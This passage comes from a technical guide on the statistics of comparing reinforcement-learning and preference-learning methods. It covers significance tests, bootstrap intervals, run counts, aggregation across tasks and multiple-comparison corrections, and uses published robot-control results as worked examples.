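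|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Medium-Replay | 73.2 ± 4.7 | 59.7 ± 25.8 | 13.5 | −18 to 45 | 1.15 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Walker-Medium-Replay | 50.9 ± 5.1 | 43.3 ± 39.8 | 7.6 | −42 to 57 | 0.42 | 4.1 | 0.69 |
| HalfCheetah-Medium-Replay | 40.8 ± 0.4 | 42.3 ± 0.5 | −1.5 | −2.2 to −0.8 | −5.24 | 7.6 | 0.001 |
| Hopper-Medium-Expert | 107.2 ± 5.2 | 67.8 ± 32.3 | 39.4 | −0.5 to 79 | 2.69 | 4.2 | 0.052 |
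| Walker-Medium-Expert | 108.6 ± 0.1 | 109.8 ± 0.4 | −1.2 | −1.7 to −0.7 | −6.51 | 4.5 | 0.002 |
| HalfCheetah-Medium-Expert | 92.6 ± 0.7 | 83.6 ± 3.8 | 9.0 | 4.3 to 13.7 | 5.21 | 4.3 | 0.005 |

If An and colleagues calculated the standard deviations by dividing by the number of runs, rather than by one less, every t statistic would be 11% smaller, but no row's p-value would cross 0.05.

### Significance is not size

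On the three medium-replay datasets, only the smallest difference is significant. DPPO scores 1.5 points lower than PT+IQL on HalfCheetah, a loss of about 3.5%. Five runs are enough to establish this difference because HalfCheetah scores vary so little between runs, but few people would choose between two methods over a difference that small. On Hopper-Medium-Expert, DPPO leads by 39.4 points, but the difference narrowly misses significance.

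The p-value mixes the size of a difference with how precisely the experiment measured it, but the confidence interval shows the two separately. The HalfCheetah-Medium-Replay interval, −2.2 to −0.8, contains only small losses. The Walker-Medium-Replay interval, −42 to 57, includes both huge losses and huge gains, so the experiment is too imprecise to show whether the methods perform equally well on that task.

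An and colleagues describe DPPO as "superior or comparable" to the other preference-based methods on all six datasets. Against PT+IQL, the test supports "superior" on one of them, HalfCheetah-Medium-Expert. "Comparable" is a fair description of the two small losses if a gap of one or two points doesn't matter, but a significance test can't show whether it does.

An and colleagues also say that DPPO's results vary less, and the evidence for this is stronger. The variance (the squared standard deviation) of PT+IQL's scores is 30 times DPPO's on Hopper-Medium-Replay and 61 times on Walker-Medium-Replay. With five scores per method, a ratio above 9.6 is significant if the scores follow a bell curve. PT+IQL's Walker scores probably don't, since their mean of 43.3 and standard deviation of 39.8 are what one would get if, say, two runs scored 0 and three scored about 72. An and colleagues saw PT+IQL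 fail outright in a related test, where a policy trained on 200 Hopper labels learned to stand still. DPPO's advantage on these datasets may therefore be that it fails less often, which a comparison of means over five runs is poorly suited to detect.

None of these p-values account for the problems in the previous section. If the baseline was weak or the choice of settings was lucky, a test on five seeds can't separate the resulting advantage from the method's own effect. A small p-value then shows only that repeating the same unfair comparison would probably give the same result.

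### Two groups of runs from the same code

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives an example of a false positive from ordinary reinforcement learning. It compares "Algo1" and "Algo2", two names for the same public implementation of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control. Each was run five times on HalfCheetah, and every run was scored by its last 100 evaluation episodes. Algo1's learning curve was clearly higher, and Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031.

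A test that should give false positives 5% of the time can give one without being flawed. To measure the actual rate, Colas and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one DDPG variant and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave false positives slightly more than 5% of the time, probably because the scores seemed to form two clusters rather than a bell curve.

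Their other experiment illustrates the opposite error, which is missing a real difference. It compared two ways of making DDPG explore, by adding noise to the robot's actions or to the network's parameters. Over five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference of 1,382 is 39% of the lower score, yet the p-value was 0.1. Colas and colleagues calculated that a one-sided test with five runs of each would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time. A two-sided test would miss it roughly two times in three.

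They then used ten runs per variant. The averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the paper reports a p-value of 0.0037. A two-sided test using the printed means and standard deviations gives about 0.011, which is still significant. A researcher who had stopped at five runs could easily have reported that the choice of noise made no difference.

### The bootstrap interval

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the scores and needs no assumption that they are bell-shaped. For two methods with five runs each, it works as follows:

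1. Draw five scores at random from the new method's five, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the older method.
2. Average each set of five and record the difference between the two averages.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 differences and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that is left is the 95% interval, and the difference counts as significant if the range excludes zero.

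The bootstrap treats the observed runs as every result the method could produce, which works badly when there are only five runs. For two methods with equal spread, the bootstrap interval extends only about 1.75 standard errors on either side of the difference, while Welch's extends 2.31. Luck alone produces a gap of more than 1.75 standard errors about 12% of the time. Colas and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of about 10% for the bootstrap with five of their DDPG runs per group. The bootstrap interval also wrongly indicated a difference between the two identical algorithms, ranging from 259 to 1,564 points.

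Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared six tests on simulated scores and on 192 HalfCheetah runs each of two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3. They recommend Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs. The false-positive rate of Welch's test also rose, to about 10%, when one method's scores were strongly skewed, so they suggest a stricter significance level, such as 0.01, when in doubt.

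*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running such experiments, instead recommends the bootstrap as the default. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the guide also says five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and its examples use 30 or 50. With the five or ten runs typical of preference-learning papers, Welch's test is safer. It is also usually the only one a reader can use, since the bootstrap needs every run's score and most papers report only a mean and a ± value.

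### How many runs a comparison needs

A researcher can estimate the necessary number of runs before starting. For 80% power at the 5% level,

runs per method = 15.7 × (standard deviation / gain)².

The factor of 15.7 comes from two requirements. A difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and for 80% of experiments to exceed that threshold, the true gain must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. With n runs per method, the standard error of the difference is the standard deviation times √(2/n). Solving for n gives 2 × 2.80², or 15.7, times the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the true gain. If the two methods have different standard deviations, the formula uses the square root of the average of their squares.

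The table combines this formula with the power that Colas and colleagues measured for Welch's test in their 2019 simulations with bell-shaped scores.

| True gain, in standard deviations | Runs per method from the formula | Power with 3 runs | Power with 5 runs | Power with 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 37% | 77% | 99% |
| 1 | 16 | 12% | 27% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 63 | 5% | 9% | 19% |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small, because it treats the spread as known. In the first row it gives four runs, but even five fall just short of 80% power.

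Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies the same formula to scores with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Detecting a five-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a three-point gain 44 and a two-point gain 99. On simulated robots, the standard deviation is often at least as large. It is about six points for the PAWS result quoted earlier, 74% on Sweep Into, so ten runs per method would reliably detect a gain of about eight points but not one of three.

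For DPPO and PT+IQL on Hopper-Medium-Replay, the combined standard deviation is 18.5, and detecting a true gain of 13.5 points would take 30 runs per method. Detecting a true gain of 7.6 points on Walker-Medium-Replay would take 219. Five runs are far too few in both cases. However, the observed gains are too uncertain to be a good basis for planning a new experiment, so it is better to plan around the smallest gain that would matter in practice.

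The standard deviation in the formula has to be estimated from earlier runs, and that estimate is uncertain too. According to Colas and colleagues, an estimate from five runs is 6% too low on average and can easily be 40% too low. In their example, a 40% underestimate leads a researcher to plan seven runs per method when the comparison needs 17. They recommend at least 20 preliminary runs, which is more than most papers use for their final results.

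Low power also inflates the gains that reach significance. With five runs per method, an observed gap usually has to be at least about 1.5 standard deviations to pass the test. If the true gain is one standard deviation, most experiments that detect it will overstate it, often by half or more. A reader who sees only the significant results will expect larger gains than a repeat experiment would find.

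### How fast intervals narrow in practice

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding runs, using a new set of MuJoCo-based tasks. CRAX is a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, in which the agent collects an ordinary reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit, so it involves no preferences. It runs on graphics processors, which made it practical to train eight methods 20 times on each of eight tasks.

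They averaged the half-width of the 95% confidence interval, as a percentage of the mean, over methods, tasks, and both reward and cost. It was about 90% with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten runs, the half-width ranged from around 5% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest, where training occasionally failed. Some of the early improvement comes from the t distribution itself. An interval based on it extends 9.0 standard deviations either side of the mean with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten.

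Tomilin and colleagues conclude that runs beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, although they use ten for their own main results. Whether five are enough depends on the size of the claimed gain. If each method's score is uncertain by 22%, two methods must differ by between a quarter and a third for the difference to be significant. That precision may be enough to show that a method works at all, but new preference-learning methods often claim smaller gains over their closest rival.

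Small samples can also make a result look more certain than it is. On two CRAX tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to agree. A reader who saw only those three runs could not have known this.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Two methods can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, so checking whether error bars overlap, as many readers do, is too strict a test. Suppose two methods score 74 and 64 over five runs each, both with a standard deviation of 6. Their intervals are 66.6 to 81.4 and 56.6 to 71.4, which overlap by almost five points, but Welch's test gives a p-value of 0.03.

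Two means can differ significantly even if their 95% intervals overlap, because independent errors partly cancel. If both means have the same standard error, the standard error of their difference is √2 (about 1.41) times as large, not twice as large. Requiring the intervals not to overlap adds the two errors in full, which is equivalent to requiring a p-value below roughly 0.005 instead of 0.05. Intervals that don't overlap therefore do indicate a significant difference.

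The mistake is common well beyond machine learning. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which a large majority of scientists judged two significantly different results equivalent because their error bars overlapped. A guide for ecologists, *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, lists the same inference among the common misreadings of confidence intervals. Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values* suggest drawing 84% intervals instead, because checking whether they overlap agrees fairly well with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

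A further difficulty is that the ± in preference-learning tables may not be a 95% interval. If it is one standard error, the intervals for two methods can fail to overlap even when the p-value is as high as 0.2, with five runs per method. If it is one standard deviation, intervals that don't overlap mean a p-value of at most 0.07 with three runs per method and at most 0.013 with five. Calculating t takes only a minute and avoids these problems.

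### When to pair seeds

Researchers often run every method with the same list of seeds, for instance 0 to 4. They could then subtract the two scores for each seed and test whether the average difference is zero. This *paired* test is more precise if seeds that suit one method also suit the other. With equal spreads and a correlation ρ between the paired scores,

standard error with pairing = standard error without pairing × √(1 − ρ).

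Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested pairing by seed in a simulated economy where a government learns to set taxes, with and without a basic income. Over 22 seeds, the correlations between paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027, while the unpaired interval was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. According to Sharma, the results were correlated because the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes the government settled on, and adding a basic income seldom changed the regime.

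Two preference-learning methods probably would not show such high correlations. Sharma compared one algorithm with and without an extra policy instrument, whereas two different methods usually have different networks and draw random numbers in a different order. After a few steps, their runs no longer share the same random events, even with the same seed. In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues treat runs of different algorithms as unpaired. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the comparison less precise.

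Pairing can also widen the confidence interval when there are few runs. Five pairs leave 4 degrees of freedom, against 8 for an unpaired test with equal spreads, so the correlation has to exceed about 0.31 before pairing narrows the interval. In this field, the case for pairing is strongest when two methods share something more substantial than a seed number, such as the same set of labels. In the human-preference test of PAWS, for example, pairing the methods by person would remove the differences between people's labels from the comparison.

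### When scores have only two outcomes

A t-test gives odd results when runs either solve a task or fail completely. Li and colleagues' MountainCar result was eight successes in ten runs against none, for which Welch's test gives a t of about 6 and a p-value of 0.0002. Their earlier three-run test had one success, for which it gives a t of exactly 1 and a p-value of 0.42.

The mean difference divided by its standard error is always 1 when every baseline run gets the same failing score and the new method gets that score in two of its three runs and a higher one in the third. A success worth 5,000 points is then no more significant than one worth 50, because a larger success raises the standard error as much as the mean.

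For outcomes like these, it is better to count successes and apply *Fisher's exact test*, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven between two equally reliable methods. Eight successes in ten runs against none in ten gives a p-value of 0.0007. With five runs each, four successes against none just reaches significance (0.048), but three against none does not (0.17). With three runs each, no result can be significant, because even three successes against none gives 0.10.

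Rare failures are a bigger problem because a small sample may contain none of them. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of DQN, a standard algorithm, which does very badly in about 5% of runs on a simple navigation task called PuddleWorld. Ten runs therefore have a 60% chance of including no such failure. When that happens, the sample average is too high and the spread too small, and most of the interval methods tested on one such sample missed the true mean. On this task, accurate bootstrap intervals required about 20 runs, and a good estimate of the mean required 30.

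A short limit on episode length can also hide failures. MountainCar originally had no time limit, and an early learner could wander for thousands of steps in its first episode. The 200-step limit, added later, hides how long a car would have stayed stuck. The guide found that a short limit like this made one algorithm's average look better and its runs look more alike.

### No agreed threshold in preference learning

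Preference-learning research has no agreed number of runs, significance level or test. The papers in the previous section's table mostly use three to ten runs and report no tests, and practice varies further in other papers. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses eight seeds and, like PAWS, reports the peak of a smoothed, seed-averaged score. It notes that earlier papers either leave the calculation unclear or report an unsmoothed maximum.

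*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) comes closer to meeting the statistical requirements, although its tasks do not use MuJoCo robots. Its main results originally used three seeds. The researchers then increased this to nine and added a significance analysis, but limited computing power meant that most of the longer comparisons covered fewer rounds of training than the original. They report that their method significantly beat every baseline in all environments but one "in at least one iteration". This criterion is weaker than a single test at a point fixed in advance, because testing at many points and counting any success makes a chance success more likely.

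The analysis also drops the two best and two worst of the nine runs before averaging. This protects the average from outliers, but if a method failed completely in two runs, those failures would not lower its average.

The 0.05 level is a convention borrowed from other sciences. Of the general guides, the one by Colas and colleagues comes closest to a rule for the number of runs, with about 20 per method to detect a gain of one standard deviation.

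## Combining results from several tasks

With five or ten runs per method, a test on one task detects only large gains, so most papers base their main claim on several tasks. They usually average the scores across the tasks and call the method with the higher average better. The result depends on how they weight the tasks and handle extreme scores, and two reasonable choices can favor different methods.

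### One table, several summaries

The table gives invented scores for an old and a new method on six tasks, scaled so that a reference policy scores 100. Each method has two runs per task to keep the arithmetic short, but a real comparison would need more.

| Task | Old method, two runs | Mean | New method, two runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12, 16 | 14 | 15, 19 | 17 |
| Walker | 30, 34 | 32 | 33, 37 | 35 |
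| HalfCheetah | 60, 64 | 62 | 40, 44 | 42 |
| Swimmer | 66, 70 | 68 | 46, 50 | 48 |
| Humanoid | 80, 84 | 82 | 83, 87 | 85 |
| Ant | 90, 94 | 92 | 136, 148 | 142 |

The common summaries of these 24 scores disagree about which method is better:

| Summary | Old | New | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58.3 | 61.5 | New |
| Median | 65 | 45 | Old |
| Interquartile mean | 62.3 | 50.0 | Old |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 41.7 | 45.5 | Old |
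| Probability of improvement | 46% | 54% | New |
| Share of runs above 35 | 67% | 75% | New |
| Share of runs above 55 | 67% | 33% | Old |
| Share of runs above 85 | 17% | 25% | New |

The *mean* is the average of the six task means. The new method leads on this measure only because of Ant. Without that task, the averages would be 51.6 for the old method and 45.4 for the new one. The same problem occurs in research on Atari video games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) avoids the mean because agents master a few games, such as Breakout and Boxing, so easily that those games would inflate it.

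The *median* is the middle task mean, or the point halfway between the third and fourth when there are six tasks. Ant no longer dominates the result, but the exact values of the other means outside the middle two don't affect it either. If the new method scored zero on both Hopper and Walker, its median would still be 45.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the *interquartile mean* (IQM) as a compromise. It pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the new method, this removes 15, 19, 33, 87, 136 and 148 and leaves 37, 40, 44, 46, 50 and 83, which average 50. Zero scores on Hopper and Walker would lower this average by about six points.

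Trimming can also remove the tasks on which a method is most useful. *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (2024) reports a case from ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robots. Its method, AD, had a better mean and median than the standard algorithm SAC but a slightly worse IQM, because the IQM excluded the difficult Hopper task, where AD did best. The IQMs of two methods can also cover different tasks, because trimming removes each method's own extreme scores.

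The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall below a target, here 100, with scores above the target counting as no shortfall. It suits cases where improvement beyond the target has little value. In the example, capping the new method's Ant scores at 100 puts the old method ahead.

The *probability of improvement* ignores the size of gains. For each task, it is the share of all pairings of a new run with an old run that the new run wins, with ties counting as half:

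P(new > old) = average over tasks of [ (wins + ½ × ties) / (new runs × old runs) ].

On Hopper, the new method wins three of the four pairings, losing only when its 15 is paired with the old method's 16. It also wins three of four on Walker and Humanoid. It wins all four on Ant and none on HalfCheetah or Swimmer, so the average is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0 + 0 + 0.75 + 1) / 6, or 54%. The new method therefore wins slightly more than half of the pairings, even though its losses on HalfCheetah and Swimmer are much larger than most of its gains.

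A *performance profile* is a curve that shows, for every possible score, the share of runs that score higher, so it doesn't reduce the results to a single number. The last three rows of the table are points on this curve. If one method's curve is higher everywhere, that method has the better mean, median over runs and IQM. Here the curves cross twice. Agarwal and colleagues find that crossings are common on suites with many tasks.

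No single summary suits every purpose. Someone who wants a method that seldom does worse than the old one needs a different number from someone who will run it only on Ant-like robots. However, researchers who choose a summary after seeing the results can often find one that favours their method. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that which algorithm appeared best depended materially on the metric, the data and the tuning budget. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends paying less attention to aggregates and analysing each game separately. Preference-learning papers typically use four to sixteen tasks, few enough to print every task's scores beside the chosen average.

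### How normalisation weights the tasks

When normalised scores are averaged, tasks on which the methods' scores are further apart have more influence on the result, even though every task has the same nominal weight. The size of these gaps depends on the reference policies. Suppose a random policy scores zero on Ant and the reference policy there had scored twice as high. Every Ant score would halve, to averages of 46 for the old method and 71 for the new one. The overall means would become 50.7 for the old method and 49.7 for the new one, so the new method would lose its lead although neither method's behaviour had changed.

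B-Pref's ratio scale has the same property, because a task on which the reference agent did badly has a small denominator and so a large influence on any average. For example, many papers using Procgen, a suite of 16 games, divided their scores by those of PPO, a standard algorithm, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the resulting means depended heavily on a few games. They recommend scaling scores between each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead.

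The probability of improvement does not have this problem, because rescaling a task never changes which of two runs scored higher. It still depends on the choice of tasks. PAWS was tested on ten arm tasks and four walking tasks, so an overall average of either kind would give the arm tasks 71% of the weight.

### The stratified bootstrap

A summary over tasks needs an uncertainty as much as a mean on one task does. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *stratified bootstrap*, which extends the resampling procedure from the previous section to a whole table of tasks. Their free software library, *rliable*, carries it out as follows:

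1. For each task, draw as many runs as the method has on that task, at random and with replacement. Draws for Hopper come only from the Hopper runs, and so on.
2. Calculate the summary, for instance the IQM, from this resampled table.
3. Repeat both steps many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions for summaries and 2,000 for performance profiles and the probability of improvement.
4. Take the middle 95% of the results as the interval, as on a single task.

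Stratified resampling draws separately within each task, so every resampled table contains the same tasks in the same proportions. To compare two methods, researchers compute the difference between their summaries in each repetition.

Bootstrap intervals are more reliable when they pool several tasks than when they cover only one. Agarwal and colleagues checked this with 200 runs of one algorithm on each of 26 Atari games, drawing small sets of runs and counting how often the interval contained the average over all 200. For single games, it took at least 20 to 30 runs for the interval to contain that average close to 95% of the time, and for many games even 30 were not enough. For summaries over all 26 games, five to ten runs per game were enough, but three gave intervals that were too narrow.

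Adding tasks can't fully correct intervals based on three runs. Resampling n runs understates the variance on every task, giving (n − 1)/n of the correct value, so the interval for the mean is about 18% too narrow with three runs, 11% with five and 5% with ten. Even with a very large suite, a nominal 95% interval would capture the true mean about 89%, 92% and 94% of the time, respectively. Repeating the resampling more times doesn't help either. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) describes its 50,000 repetitions as ensuring stable estimates. They do stabilize the calculation, but each one reuses the same three runs per game.

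### Pooling a published comparison by hand

The bootstrap requires every run's score. For the mean, however, a reader can get a similar interval from a published table by combining the standard errors of the differences on the separate tasks:

standard error of the average difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_M² ) / M,

where M is the number of tasks. The six D4RL datasets from the previous section, on which DPPO competed with PT+IQL, provide an example. DPPO averages 78.9 and PT+IQL 67.8, a difference of 11.1 points. The six squared standard errors add up to 677, whose square root is 26.0, and dividing by six gives 4.3. The 95% interval is therefore about 1.6 to 20.6, with a p-value of about 0.03.

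DPPO's average gain is significant, although only one of its four individual gains is, because the average uses 30 runs per method across the six datasets and errors on separate datasets partly cancel. But Hopper-Medium-Expert contributes 59% of the total gain. Without it, the average difference falls to 5.5 points and is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.24).

### What re-analysis found in ordinary reinforcement learning

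Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published results from ordinary reinforcement learning. Their main case was Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Papers had usually compared median scores from three to five runs. They trained five leading algorithms 100 times per game, then drew small sets of those runs to see how much the median score would vary from set to set.

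The median varied enough to change conclusions. For example, the algorithm DER may be better than the algorithm OTR, although the published medians suggest the reverse. Reliably detecting a 25% improvement with medians took about 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. The median from a few runs is also biased, because noise changes which games end up in the middle. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median differed by 0.05 between three and 100 runs, while the expected interquartile mean (IQM) differed by 0.006. For comparison, SPR's average improvement over one of its rivals was 0.08.

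Their results for the DeepMind Control Suite are closer to preference learning because the tasks involve simulated robots. They compared nine algorithms on six tasks. Eight of the nine had been presented as improvements on at least one of the others, but most did not consistently rank above the algorithms they had reportedly beaten, and the intervals for their average scores overlapped heavily. As the previous section explained, overlap alone doesn't rule out a difference, but the inconsistent rankings also cast doubt on the claimed improvements. On Procgen, several claimed improvements had a probability of improvement of only 50 to 70%.

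Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests because, they argue, a yes-or-no result is easily misread. They prefer to report an interval for the size of the gain.

### B-Pref and preference learning

B-Pref introduced these statistics to preference learning in the same year. Lee and colleagues used *rliable* to calculate the IQM and a 95% interval over ten runs per task for PEBBLE and PrefPPO, their reimplementation of the 2017 method on top of PPO. They did this for six simulated teachers with different habits and errors. PEBBLE outperformed PrefPPO in most cases, with its largest gains on the two robot-arm tasks.

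The separate plots for each task show where PEBBLE's gains come from. But a single task can't be pooled with others, so the procedure reduces to an ordinary bootstrap with ten runs. Judging by the Atari checks, the resulting confidence intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. On one task, the IQM averages about the middle half of the ten runs, so it can leave out two complete failures, like the trimmed average in the previous section. This matters little for PEBBLE's large gains on the arm tasks, but it would matter in a close comparison between two methods that sometimes fail.

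### The interval holds the tasks fixed

The stratified bootstrap resamples runs but not tasks. Its interval therefore estimates how much the summary would change if someone trained the same methods again on the same tasks. In the invented table, the interval for the new method's lead in the mean would run from about one to five points. With hundreds of runs, the interval would become very narrow around the true lead, but removing Ant would still turn that lead into a deficit of about six points.

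Few papers state what their bootstrap intervals hold fixed, but *FERPO* (Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv, 2026) does. It proposes an algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning and tests it on 34 simulated-robot tasks from three suites. Its bootstrap keeps "the environment set and its equal weights fixed", and the intervals also take the observed seeds and the chosen settings as given. Because the number of runs per task ranged from seven to 20 on the largest suite, the paper gives each task the same total weight and divides it among that task's runs, so a task with 20 runs counts no more than one with seven.

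Agarwal and colleagues also tried resampling the tasks along with the runs, to estimate how the summary would change with a different set of games. The intervals became much wider, because scores differ far more between games than between runs of one game. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the general rule that the unit of resampling should match the kind of variation a claim covers. A later section covers how far a result on a few robots extends to others.

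### Whether ten runs are enough

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, are much more pessimistic about small numbers of runs. They ran eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 small environments, including pole balancing, MountainCar, a pinball game and several grid mazes. They treated the results, about 37 million runs in total, as ground truth. They then simulated 1,000 experiments at each of six sizes (10, 25, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 runs per algorithm-environment pair) and counted how often the bootstrap intervals failed.

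With equal weight on every environment, the intervals became reliable only at about 100 runs per algorithm and environment, according to the paper's text, though one figure caption gives 50. Even then the average interval was 0.15 wide, on a scale where scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. The paper also tested a weighting from game theory that prevents any algorithm from coming first merely because the weights favor it. This weighting made the intervals wider, and identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more. Adding environments reduced the uncertainty, but comparing more algorithms made the best one harder to identify.

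These numbers differ from the five to ten runs of Agarwal and colleagues because the two groups had different requirements. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the interval for one algorithm contained its true score, while Jordan and colleagues checked whether the intervals for all eight algorithms did so at the same time. Jordan and colleagues also scored each algorithm relative to the others, whose performance was uncertain too, and used the mean rather than the IQM because they wanted failure on some problems to lower an algorithm's score. A paper needs something like their standard to rank eight methods, but not to claim a large gain over a single baseline.

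Jordan and colleagues conclude that rigorous benchmarking takes too many resources to be the only evidence for an idea. Benchmarking also shows which algorithm did well without showing why. They argue for adding controlled experiments about how an algorithm works, which they call scientific testing. In one example, they tested whether exploration methods improve an agent's behaviour everywhere or only in the places it visits often. They ran each method 100 times in a small grid of four rooms and measured how far the learned estimates of future reward were from the best achievable values. Restarting the agent in rarely visited places led to improvement over a larger part of the grid. Of 144 empirical reinforcement-learning papers from the NeurIPS 2022 conference, 131 contained benchmark comparisons and only 51 contained experiments of this kind.

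Researchers will seldom run 100 seeds on a task that takes hours, so a statistical method that extracts more information from ten is useful. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) notes that the stratified bootstrap greatly reduces the number of runs needed per environment on a large suite. Preference-learning suites are smaller, however. Six tasks with five runs each give 30 scores per method, compared with 130 for the same number of runs per game on Atari 100k. Robust statistics on ten runs should be enough to confirm a big improvement over PEBBLE, but not to rank several recent methods that are a few points apart. For those methods, an experiment on the mechanism a paper proposes is likely to be more informative than another column of benchmark scores.

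### Correcting for many comparisons

A results table with ten tasks can lead researchers to run ten separate tests. If two methods are equally good on every task and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one test is significant at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With three more baselines, there are 40 tests, and on average two will be significant by chance, again with no real differences between the methods.

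The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For ten tests, each p-value has to be below 0.005. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent, but it reduces power. By the formula in the previous section, reaching 80% power at the 0.005 level takes about 70% more runs than at the 0.05 level.

Controlling the *false discovery rate* is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of having any. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with 0.05 × i / k. The last p-value below its threshold counts as significant, as do all smaller ones. Suppose the p-values on six tasks are 0.004, 0.012, 0.02, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6. Bonferroni's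 threshold is 0.0083, so only the result with 0.004 is significant. The thresholds for the false discovery rate are 0.0083, 0.017, 0.025, 0.033, 0.042 and 0.05, so the first four results are significant. This approach suits a paper that lists the tasks on which its method helps, if an occasional mistake in the list is acceptable.

Sanokowski and colleagues made 14 comparisons between methods across their three suites, so they applied Bonferroni's correction and used 99.64% confidence intervals instead of 95%. On 22 DeepMind Control tasks, FERPO had an IQM of 897.7, and its closest rival, REPPO, had 891.0. The corrected interval for the difference ran from −6.9 to 20.7, so FERPO's lead could easily be due to chance. On four humanoid robot tasks, REPPO was ahead, and the corrected interval excluded zero.

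Researchers who choose one comparison and one summary statistic in advance don't need to correct that comparison for multiple testing. Any correction should cover every comparison they tried, including unreported ones. Calculating the mean, the median and the IQM before choosing one to report is also multiple testing.

### Counting wins with the sign test

Many papers report only a mean for each task and note that their method wins on all of them. The *sign test* measures how strong that evidence is. If two methods are equally good on every task, each task is like a coin toss, so the chance that the new method wins all k tasks is 0.5^k. A two-sided test doubles this to include the chance that the old method wins them all.

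| Tasks | Two-sided p for winning on all | Wins needed for p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | not possible |
| 5 | 0.0625 | not possible |
| 6 | 0.031 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 9 |
| 16 | 0.00003 | 13 |

If two methods are equally good, one or the other will win on all three tasks a quarter of the time by chance. Even five wins out of five are not significant at the usual 0.05 level (two-sided p = 0.0625). A table that bolds one method's results on all three or four tasks is therefore weak evidence that the method is better if the reader doesn't know how much results vary between runs.

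The sign test uses only the direction of each difference, so it needs no standard deviations and isn't affected by normalisation, but it ignores how large the differences are. DPPO beats PT+IQL on four of the six D4RL datasets, which gives a p-value of 0.69, whereas the test on the average gain gave about 0.03. The p-values differ because DPPO's gains were mostly large and its losses tiny. Conversely, a method that wins by half a point on each of six tasks would be significant under the sign test, even though the improvement is too small to notice.

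The test also assumes that the tasks are independent. The six D4RL datasets cover only three robots, with two datasets for each. If a method that suits Hopper tends to win on both Hopper datasets, six wins could be little stronger evidence than three, and the p-value would be closer to 0.25 than 0.031.

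## A worked case: preference losses on a three-legged ant

In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano and colleagues compare DPO and related methods on simulated robots more carefully than most papers in this field. They trained 25 agents for every method and condition, stated that ± is a standard error, and tuned the older methods. They claim that, for each kind of training data they considered, an automated search found a loss function that "significantly outperforms all baselines". The published numbers are detailed enough to check this claim.

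*Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) is the first of several versions of this work. Alfano and colleagues presented the final version at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The robot results below come from the later versions.

### The task and its labels

Three-legged Ant is a custom variant of Gym's Ant task that heavily penalises any use of the fourth leg. An agent trained on ordinary Ant, called the original, scores about 1,700 in this variant. An agent trained directly on the variant's reward, called the target, scores about 3,900. The learner starts as the original and has to become like the target. It learns from 1,280 labelled pairs of trajectories and cannot practise in the simulator. The setup imitates language-model training, in which a capable model has to adopt a new style.

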